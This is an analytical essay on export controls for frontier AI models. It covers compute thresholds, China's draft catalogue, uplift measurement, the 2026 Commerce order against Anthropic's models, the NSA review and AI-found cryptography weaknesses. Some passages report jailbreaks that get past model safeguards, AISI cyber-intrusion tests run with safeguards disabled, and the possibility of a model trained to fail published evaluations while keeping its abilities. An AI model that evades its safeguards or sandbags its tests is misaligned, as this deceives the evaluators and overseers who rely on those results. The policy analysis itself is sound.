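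The Law Reform Institute, whose account appears in Just Security, tested whether this happens in practice. It worked with an ITAR expert who had previously analyzed commodity jurisdiction requests for DDTC. They asked publicly available frontier models from four leading US developers about several categories of defense articles on the Munitions List. They asked directly, without "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). Every model produced information that would likely count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The institute has not disclosed the categories, to avoid providing a guide for evading the rules.

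The institute describes the test as a proof of concept, not a comprehensive benchmark. Nobody checked the answers by building anything from them. "Likely" reflects an expert's judgment, not a DDTC ruling, and expert departments disagreed about a third of doubtful products in GAO's audit. The published account gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether a model produced controlled data once or consistently.

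More importantly, the test did not measure uplift. An answer can be technical data under the ITAR and still be worthless to an army that solved the same problem decades ago. A model could also help a general staff plan a campaign much faster without producing anything that matches an entry on the Munitions List.

The institute gives three reasons why the exclusions for public information often won't cover a model's answers, even though models learn largely from public text. A model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contained. Some of its training material may be "published" under the EAR but not in the "public domain" under the ITAR. And an answer to one user isn't available to the public merely because the chatbot is. The first reason seems the most important, but it is very hard to apply, because somebody would have to establish that a given paragraph had never appeared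 anywhere.

It is also unclear who the exporter would be. The institute argues that the exporter is the company that developed the model and gives users access, at least if it keeps the weights private, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Under strict liability, a user's jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company. The article does not address BIS's cloud opinions, which put the responsibility on the customer. Those opinions concerned customers who processed their own data, so a court could accept both positions, but a developer can't be sure it would.

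Self-classification would fail for a model's outputs even if the law were clear. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, while a chatbot answers in seconds. The company can't classify the answers in advance because they don't exist until a user asks for them. Whether it needs a license also depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can misstate. The institute concludes that developers can't judge outputs reliably in real time and can't block every sensitive subject without making their models much less useful. It recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive fields and not demand perfect compliance.

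The problem is more manageable inside the company. Developers' staff, many of them foreign nationals, often use models before the final safeguards are in place. The institute recommends "technology control plans" like those universities and defense contractors already use, with logs of what people asked the model, staff screening and regular audits.

### A line based on training compute

If outputs are too numerous to classify and access may not be an export, a control list would have to describe the weights or the whole product. The simplest description uses the amount of computation that went into training. In ECCN 4E091, BIS set the line at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For most language models, engineers estimate the total with

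$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the weights) that the model uses for each piece of text and $D$ is the number of pieces, or tokens, in the training data. A model that uses one trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is just over the line.

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, without testing the model or knowing anything about foreign armies. In that respect compute is as good a criterion as the gateway's speed. But compute doesn't measure what the model can do. A more efficient training method can produce the same abilities with less compute, and a customer can fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of one task) with a tiny fraction of the original compute.

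BIS partly allowed for alternatives through the confirmation procedure described earlier, because its compute threshold would have risen as published models improved.

Developers never had to use any of this. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which had created the entry, and BIS says it never enforced the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the regulations. A US developer now has no published threshold to compare its general-purpose models against, so self-classification lacks the first of its five conditions.

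### China's Announcement No. 48

China has proposed a much more detailed list. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The ministries invited comments until November 15.

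The journalist 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine 南风窗, sets out the proposed thresholds. These are the main ones for restricted technologies, which would need a license:

| Technology | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Core technology of large models | Any one of: at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations; at least 2 trillion parameters; abilities among the world's top ten |
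| Planning by AI agents | Chains of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on the subtasks |
| Cooperation between agents | At least 60 agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85% consistency |
| Use of tools | At least 200 outside tools, with 90% accuracy in choosing among them and 90% success in combining three or more |

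A separate entry covers agents that make decisions in real time. To fall under it, a system must plan 20 steps ahead or coordinate 10 agents, control at least 10 units with a delay of at most 200 milliseconds, and beat 90% of people on a standard game benchmark. 荣智慧 places this entry among controls on technology with civilian and defense uses, and notes that it could also affect the software behind Chinese AI players of *StarCraft II*.

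Other entries depend on a model's training data or purpose. China would ban exports of models trained on its "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on its "important data." It would also ban exports of high-performance agents made mainly for defense or other highly sensitive uses.

The thresholds for large models can give conflicting results. According to 荣智慧, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the size limit, but it ranks among the top ten, so a list based on size alone would have missed it. A model can also exceed the size limit but stay below the compute threshold, because many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. For example, a hypothetical model with 2.5 trillion parameters would be well over the size limit, but if it used 50 billion of them per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would need only about 9 ×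 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold.

The agent thresholds are closer to what a military user would care about, but they are incomplete. A 90% success rate means little until someone specifies the tasks, and two honest companies could get different results by using different tests. A top-ten ranking also requires someone to choose the leaderboard. A model could be controlled one month and no longer controlled the next because competitors had released better ones.

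Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters have to register before they export any of the listed technologies. They report their identity, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The announcement does not mention a waiting period or an approval. Chinese officials would still learn of an export in advance, whereas BIS may receive a US company's annual encryption report more than a year after the export.

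Companies decide for themselves whether they need to register, and can consult the ministries if they have difficulty, according to a ministry spokesperson in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). This is self-classification of AI models using numerical thresholds. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, less than a week after the announcement, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. Two companies are too few to show how well the system works, and registering is much easier than waiting for a license.

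The Chinese ministries also had to decide what the item was. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部) requires registration when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can also require registration in other cases by issuing a notice, somewhat as BIS does with is-informed letters. Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent, helps explain the concern with ownership. The company moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Meta, but Chinese authorities blocked the deal in April 2026.

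The spokesperson said that providing a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface would not count as exporting the technology. Installing it on a customer's servers abroad would count, though a company could get an automatic license to run the model on its own overseas cloud. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the same exclusion for programming interfaces. China has proposed roughly the same distinction that BIS drew in its cloud opinions, a few months after the US Commerce Department departed from it.

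The Chinese proposal, too, excludes technology that is already open source, and it would give companies automatic licenses for new open-source releases. 荣智慧 expects this to exempt the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is similarly large but closed. The exemption would be odd if the purpose were to limit military uplift, since any army can download an open model, but the ministry also gives other reasons, including support for open-source development.

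### A line based on measured uplift

A third possibility is to measure uplift directly and control any model that adds more than a set amount. Suppose the government chooses a threshold of 20 percentage points on some military task. A team succeeds at the task 20% of the time with ordinary tools, 45% with a free open-weight model, and 50% with a new model that its developer has to classify.

The new model adds 30 percentage points to the team's success rate when compared with ordinary tools, which puts it over the threshold, but only 5 when compared with the free model, which puts it far below. If the team can get and run the free model, 5 is the right figure. But a state laboratory may already succeed 90% of the time. No model could add more than 10 points there, so a developer that tested only with this laboratory would never classify a model as controlled.

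The answer also depends on how the testers set up the models. These figures are invented too:

| Comparison | Without new model | With new model | Uplift in points | Over 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 20% | 50% | 30 | Yes |
| Ordinary tools, with the new model's safeguards on | 20% | 32% | 12 | No |
| Free model | 45% | 50% | 5 | No |
| Free model, better prompts for the new model only | 45% | 66% | 21 | Yes |
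| Free model, new model fine-tuned | 45% | 70% | 25 | Yes |
| Free model, both models fine-tuned | 62% | 70% | 8 | No |
| State laboratory | 90% | At most 100% | At most 10 | No |

The new model's weights are the same in every row except the two that involve fine-tuning. Safeguards lower the score only until someone bypasses them, and Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' defenses more than 70% of the time. Better prompts raise the score, and someone may discover them a year after the developer has classified the model. A fair test would put equal effort into the free model and the new one, but a developer that wanted a low result could tune the free model carefully and use its own carelessly.

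Chance adds to the problem. If testers made 100 independent attempts with each model and measured success rates of 66% and 45%, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{100} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}} \approx 0.135,$$

or 13.5 points. The true uplift could plausibly be anything from about 8 to 35 points. To get the margin down to one point, they would need about 18,000 attempts with each model. Software can make that many attempts at a short task, but teams of military analysts can't.

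Developers could measure each model's uplift perfectly and still miss a dangerous trend. Suppose they release four free models in succession, each raising the team's success rate by 15 points, taking it from 20% to 80% in total. No model exceeds the threshold, because each becomes the baseline for the next. The team has gained 60 points without any developer misclassifying a model. The government could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date, but it would then eventually control models that add nothing to what everyone already has.

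### Rough proxies and foreign availability

A defender of the export system could fairly answer that its lists have never measured military effect either. An encrypted gateway at 251 Mbps is no more useful to an army than one at 249 Mbps, but the rules treat them differently. BIS estimates a chip's transistor count from its area. Officials accept some wrong results from these rough proxies because companies can check them. A compute threshold will also misclassify some models, but that alone is not a good reason to reject it.

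The answer is good, but it depends on the proxy keeping roughly the same relation to what officials care about. A gateway's speed is the property BIS wanted to limit. Training compute is an indirect measure of a model's abilities, which are themselves an indirect measure of uplift, so the proxy needs more frequent revision. Companies can also exploit the gap between a proxy and its purpose, as Teledyne FLIR did with the price of its drone camera.

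Export law also takes alternatives into account through the EAR's foreign availability provisions, which let BIS remove or loosen a control when buyers can get comparable items from foreign sources. Judging the baseline is therefore the government's job, and the exporter has to obey the existing rule until officials act, as Boeing learned. Just Security argues that officials should consider foreign availability for AI too, but notes that the provisions were designed for one item at a time, not for models that can produce controlled information in many fields. Officials would also have to act quickly, since a new free model can change the baseline overnight.

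Officials could still turn uplift into something a developer can check. In the example, they could add the 20 points to the free model's 45% and publish a limit of 65% on a named test, with fixed rules for prompting and fine-tuning. Depending on those rules, the new model would pass at 50% or fail at 66% or 70%, so the rules would matter as much as the limit. Anyone can download the free model and confirm the 45%, but a developer has no way to find out the state laboratory's 90%.

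## How the US government already judges frontier AI models

In June 2026, US officials began judging individual AI models without a published list to compare them with or an agreed measure of uplift. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two models away from foreigners. The White House set up a voluntary review in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, decides which models need attention before release.

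### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. Fable was the consumer product, with guardrails meant to block dangerous requests. On June 12, three days after Fable's launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. The letter required Anthropic to have a license to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

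Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign. By midnight it had disabled both models for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The order about foreigners therefore also cut off Americans, including people who used the models to defend computer networks.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. Mayer Brown reports that he exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not offer a similar exemption for Fable 5. On June 30, after tests of new safeguards, the Commerce Department withdrew the order, 18 days after imposing it.

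In export law's terms, Commerce licensed two named models without classifying them. It decided who could use them but did not place them in an entry on the Commerce Control List. No suitable entry existed because the government had already abandoned the one for model weights. The exemption shows why officials might prefer this approach. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both a power company's security team and the hackers attacking the company, so a classification that ignores the user can't distinguish between the two users.

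### A dispute about the baseline

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks described the result of the jailbreak as "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export order as a last resort.

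Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same problem. According to the R Street Institute, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a program's code and fix the flaws. A security researcher who reviewed the findings said the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI."

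Sacks and Anthropic were partly answering different questions. Sacks described what the model could do, while Anthropic argued that the model added little to what an attacker could already do with GPT-5.5. Anthropic was making an argument about uplift, similar to Boeing's argument about the gyro chip.

Anthropic's argument is incomplete because the testers found minor flaws on one occasion, and more skilled users might have produced something much worse with the same jailbreak. Mayer Brown describes the government's concern as access to the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working code to exploit them. To settle the matter, someone would have had to give Fable and GPT-5.5 the same hacking tasks with both models' guardrails removed. Neither side appears to have published such a comparison.

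### Objections to the order

Commerce relied on two legal provisions. One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the military-intelligence rule, which concerns particular users and uses in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review found it odd that Commerce used a rule about those countries to restrict all foreign nationals. Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

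Mayer Brown is more sympathetic to Commerce on the facts, and thinks that what the public knew about the models' offensive abilities gave it a basis for seeing an unacceptable risk that foreign military-intelligence services would use them. But the firm found no precedent for using that risk to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An order limited to the listed countries would have fit the rule better, although Anthropic might still have had to disable the models if it couldn't identify users from those countries. Commerce also had to assume that remote access to a model counts as an export, contrary to its own earlier opinions.

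Critics also objected to the procedure. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on June 16, and Anthropic said that Commerce had given no specific national security reason. The R Street Institute complained that Commerce had acted without notice or published criteria, based on a third party's claim. If Sacks is right that officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable, the company had some informal warning, but it had no hearing at which to challenge the evidence before the order took effect.

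Without a published standard, it was hard for outsiders to rule out a political motive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. None of this proves retaliation, since officials may have had evidence against Fable that they lacked against its competitors.

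Some objections concern whether the order could have worked. Export officials usually track physical goods through serial numbers and site visits, but an AI customer may register with little more than an email address and can disguise its location. Even if Anthropic had blocked every foreigner, an American could have queried the model and forwarded the answers. Rozenshtein points out that a ban covering foreign employees could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

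### The case for speed

Is-informed letters are fast, and BIS had already used them to stop sales of advanced chips. Speed is at least as valuable for a hosted AI model, because instructions for a jailbreak can spread online within hours. A commodity jurisdiction ruling takes weeks, which would be too late. The developer can also easily switch off a hosted model, which it can't do with weights that people have downloaded.

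Even a strong critic of the administration accepts part of this case. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy and the potential for abuse.

The need for speed is a good reason to act before a hearing, but a weaker reason to give a company no explanation once the model is offline. The two-week wait for the first exemption was also harmful, because the organizations defending critical infrastructure were among those that had lost access.

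### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington, DC. Legion is a US legal technology company with employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. FedEx lost a similar claim, although Legion could point to a much sharper break with the department's past practice. Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials," which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Harvard Law Review notes that this protection comes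 from a different statute than the EAR does.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access. Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, describes the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process." The court apparently never answered that question, so Commerce was still free to try the same theory again after the order was withdrawn.

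Short orders are hard to challenge because a company can suffer serious losses in 18 days, while a court may need longer to decide whether the order was lawful.

### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a test for AI models and a way for developers to submit them.

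The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities." Officials must set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and, as appropriate, other Pentagon representatives. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," but the order does not entitle a developer to see its model's score.

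A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners." The public may have to wait longer. The developer can also help officials choose the partners, who are supposed to use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

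The order does not require developers to do any of this. Section 3(c) rules out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The R Street Institute reports that the president scrapped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow the United States in its competition with China.

A developer's option to ask the government resembles a commodity jurisdiction request, except that an exporter can first compare its product with the published Munitions List. The threshold for AI models is secret, so a developer can either guess from its own hacking tests or ask. The order sets no deadline for the answer, provides no appeal if the developer disagrees, and doesn't specify when a developer should ask again after changing a model.

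The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the review could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The service also warns that the government would collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats in systems that attackers could target.

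The NSA nevertheless has an advantage as a reviewer, because it may know fairly well what a foreign state's best hacking team can already do. It could use this to set a threshold based on uplift for a real adversary, although the order calls only for an assessment of capabilities and doesn't mention a baseline.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House refused to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On August 4, officials discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to the arrangement.

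Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) writes that it reportedly covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined the last two criteria. Under the framework, several parts of the government would share the review, and companies should submit models that are as close to launch as possible.

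During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access. These restrictions could address the risk from internal use, which a review before public release would otherwise miss, because a developer's staff often use a powerful model long before customers do. But if companies submit only nearly finished models, their staff may already have been using earlier versions for months.

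Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. This is a large gap if the aim is to limit what hostile states can do, because neither the developer nor the government can recall weights that people have downloaded. A voluntary American review would have little influence over Chinese developers anyway, but the exclusion apparently applies to American open-weight models too. Developers of those American models told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit them, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

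Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that by September a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Open-source developers had largely been absent from the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on September 10 that the administration had not released the framework. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether companies in the program could still share models with foreign governments.

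No later publication has come to light, nor has any lawsuit over the framework itself. Such a suit would be difficult because, under section 5(c), the executive order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government.

### Is the review really voluntary?

The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is licensing in all but name. Its main example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released on June 26, while Anthropic's models were still under the export order, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch and was limiting it at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

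OpenAI presented the limited launch as a short-term step and the best way to reach wider availability. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI limited the launch because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. Both explanations could be true. The case came before the August framework, so it is better evidence of how the administration behaved that summer than of how the finished procedure works.

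Newer reporting strengthens the criticism. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime." VandeHei doesn't name the models or explain what happened when officials rejected one. The review would still be voluntary if a developer could ignore a rejection, but it would be a license requirement without a published rule if the developer expected an export order to follow.

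A company that considers only its own costs will ask for a ruling when $pqF > D + pL$. Here $F$ is the loss if officials find a model that the company should have submitted, and it is zero in a purely voluntary review because there is no penalty for staying away. The company would still bear the delay $D$ and might face an unwelcome finding, so it would never have a financial reason to ask. The order against Anthropic suggested to other developers that $F$ could mean 18 days without their best products. The threat that critics object to may therefore be part of why companies cooperate.

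Developers can have other reasons to take part, such as government contracts, help with security or a wish to avoid catastrophe. The NSA may also find a dangerous flaw that the developer missed. But if these reasons were enough, officials would not need the threat of an export order.

### Reasons for secrecy

The administration has not fully explained in public why it keeps the framework secret, and VandeHei found its reasons unclear. There is a reasonable security case for hiding parts of it. A published set of hacking tasks could show adversaries which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous. A threshold based on what foreign hackers can already do might reveal how closely the agency watches them. Developers could also train a model to fail the published tasks while keeping similar abilities.

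These arguments apply mainly to the benchmark and the threshold, and not obviously to the rules on who may submit a model, when the government must answer or how a company can contest a finding. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group that wants stricter federal rules, wrote on social media that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants fewer federal rules, also criticized the "behind-closed-doors" arrangement.

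In *Pulungan*, the export case about riflescopes, Judge Easterbrook condemned the government's secret ruling but accepted special procedures for classified details. The White House could similarly publish its procedure for judging models and keep the test questions secret.

### Companies report first: cryptography in 2026

The clearest case of AI companies judging the sensitivity of their own work involves cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and most other internet traffic. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the findings to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

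VandeHei dates the private discussions to the summer and adds that Google, to a lesser extent, also reported unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials worried that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

According to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post, all three companies did so. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

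The public learned of the findings on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies credited AI companies with disclosing the discoveries and said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat." The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, which relies on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses did not affect the new US standards for such encryption, and they brought forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

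In this case the companies made the first judgment and the government reviewed it, with no published threshold and apparently no formal duty to report. The companies also restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Export law alone might not have kept this information restricted. The EAR exclude published information, so a company could in principle have removed a purely mathematical discovery from their scope by publishing it.

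The case is encouraging, but the finding's importance was unusually easy to recognize. A researcher who finds a new weakness in the encryption that protects the internet will almost certainly realize that it matters to an intelligence agency. The published literature also provides a clear baseline for what was already possible, though not for what spy agencies had discovered in secret. A developer whose model makes an army's logistics 15% faster, however, may not realize that it has anything to report. The case also doesn't show how many important findings companies have kept to themselves. The companies involved were a few of the largest in the industry and already had contacts in the government.

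The NSA is considering rules that would make some of this cooperation mandatory. The Jerusalem Post reports that the agency might require security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a first look at significant findings. It might also limit what commercial users can ask AI models to do in cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide who sees what and when.

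A first look would give the NSA a conflict of interest, because it both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes. It might be tempted to keep a useful weakness secret. There is no sign that it did so here, and VandeHei reports that it issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected. But the public could not easily find out if the NSA kept a weakness secret next time.

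### The procedures compared

None of the three procedures in the table below was designed to measure uplift across the full range of military work. The State Department regularly deals with conventional weapons, but it rules only on whether an article belongs on the Munitions List. Commerce could use an is-informed letter to restrict a model that helped design artillery, if the model was subject to the EAR, but its only known order of this kind against an AI model arose from fears about hacking. The executive order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Officials may have widened that scope in the August framework by using the undefined phrase "national security risks," but the public can't tell. A closed model that greatly improved an army's targeting but was mediocre at hacking could therefore pass the cyber benchmark without anyone in government examining how it helped that army.

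| | Commodity jurisdiction procedure | One-firm order | Voluntary review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts** | Usually the manufacturer | Commerce Department | The developer, sometimes perhaps under pressure |
| **Published standard** | Yes: the Munitions List and the "critical advantage" test, though the latter is vague | Broad legal grounds, but no threshold for AI models | No: the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished |
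| **Deadline** | Preliminary response in 10 working days; applicant may ask for faster processing after 45 days | None; takes effect at once | Access for up to 30 days; no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered |
| **Binding force** | Yes: a listed product needs State Department approval for export unless an exemption applies | Yes, but only for the company that receives it | None on paper |
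| **Appeal** | Two stages inside the State Department; limited access to courts | No hearing before the 2026 order; Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned | None in the executive order |
| **Conventional weapons covered?** | Yes | Possible for models subject to the EAR; the 2026 order concerned cyber capabilities | Not by the cyber benchmark; the framework's full scope is unknown |

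## Who should judge first, who should review, and by what rules

In the cryptography case of 2026, the companies judged their own findings first and the government then reviewed them, apparently without a rule that required it. The argument for making this a permanent arrangement, and extending it to military uplift in general, has four premises:

1. The developer knows its model better than anyone else.
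2. Only the state knows what armies and intelligence services can already do without the model.
3. Officials can find and punish a developer's wrong judgments.
4. Officials can review a judgment quickly and impartially.

If all four claims are true, the developer should judge first and the state should review. The evidence from 2026 supports the claim about developers' knowledge fairly well. It gives the least support to the claim that officials would find the errors.

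### What developers know about their models

OpenAI rates its own models for danger. Under its policy, a model's cyber capability is "Critical" if, without human help, the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems or, given only a general goal, carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its model Astra, which was then unreleased.

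The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later tested two versions of Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that this network had stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations and lacked the weak path that their designers had left for models to find. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

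The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also cautions that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what the public can do with the models. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78%, but an attacker can try again for $168, so a lower rate would hardly matter to them.

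The two judgments may not have been fully independent either. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI announced its rating at the launch about a week later, so the company may already have known AISI's results.

Irregular, a private evaluator, reported more mixed findings. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite." These results are relevant to the first half of OpenAI's definition, while AISI's are relevant mainly to the second.

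One objection is that a developer may know its model's test scores without knowing the model's limits. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 did so well that METR couldn't set an upper bound on its abilities from those tasks. Anthropic presumably knew more, but it has the same problem whenever its own tests become too easy.

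A developer may also judge itself too leniently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. That threshold concerns AI systems speeding up AI research, so the disagreement is only indirect evidence about military uplift.

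The developer's first judgment has to come early and include enough evidence for someone else to check, but it doesn't have to be final, which answers both objections. OpenAI's rating met that standard reasonably well because it used a published definition that outside testers could compare with their own results.

### The state's knowledge of the baseline

None of these tests measured military uplift. A foreign intelligence service may already have people who could break into a network like Zero Energy. The model's price would then matter more than its success rate, because at $168 per network the service could use it to attack thousands of networks at once. Estimating the uplift would require knowing how many people the service has and how long they take to break into a network, which the NSA might be able to find out but OpenAI can't.

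However, states don't always know the baseline well. AISI built Zero Energy over five months with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive still admitted that he had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Officials who misjudge what the newest models can do may also misjudge what foreign armies can do with slightly older ones.

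Part of the baseline is public, and a developer can measure that part itself by giving an open-weight model the same tasks as its new model. According to AISI, open-weight models lagged the best closed models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests, and the gap had since narrowed. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

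The state therefore has to supply only the secret part, and it can do so without revealing it. Officials could compare the developer's results with classified estimates, or publish a limit on a named test without explaining how they chose it. The premise is most convincing for hacking, which the NSA studies constantly, and less so for military logistics, where even a well-informed government may have only a rough idea of how a rival's staff works.

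### Would officials find a wrong judgment?

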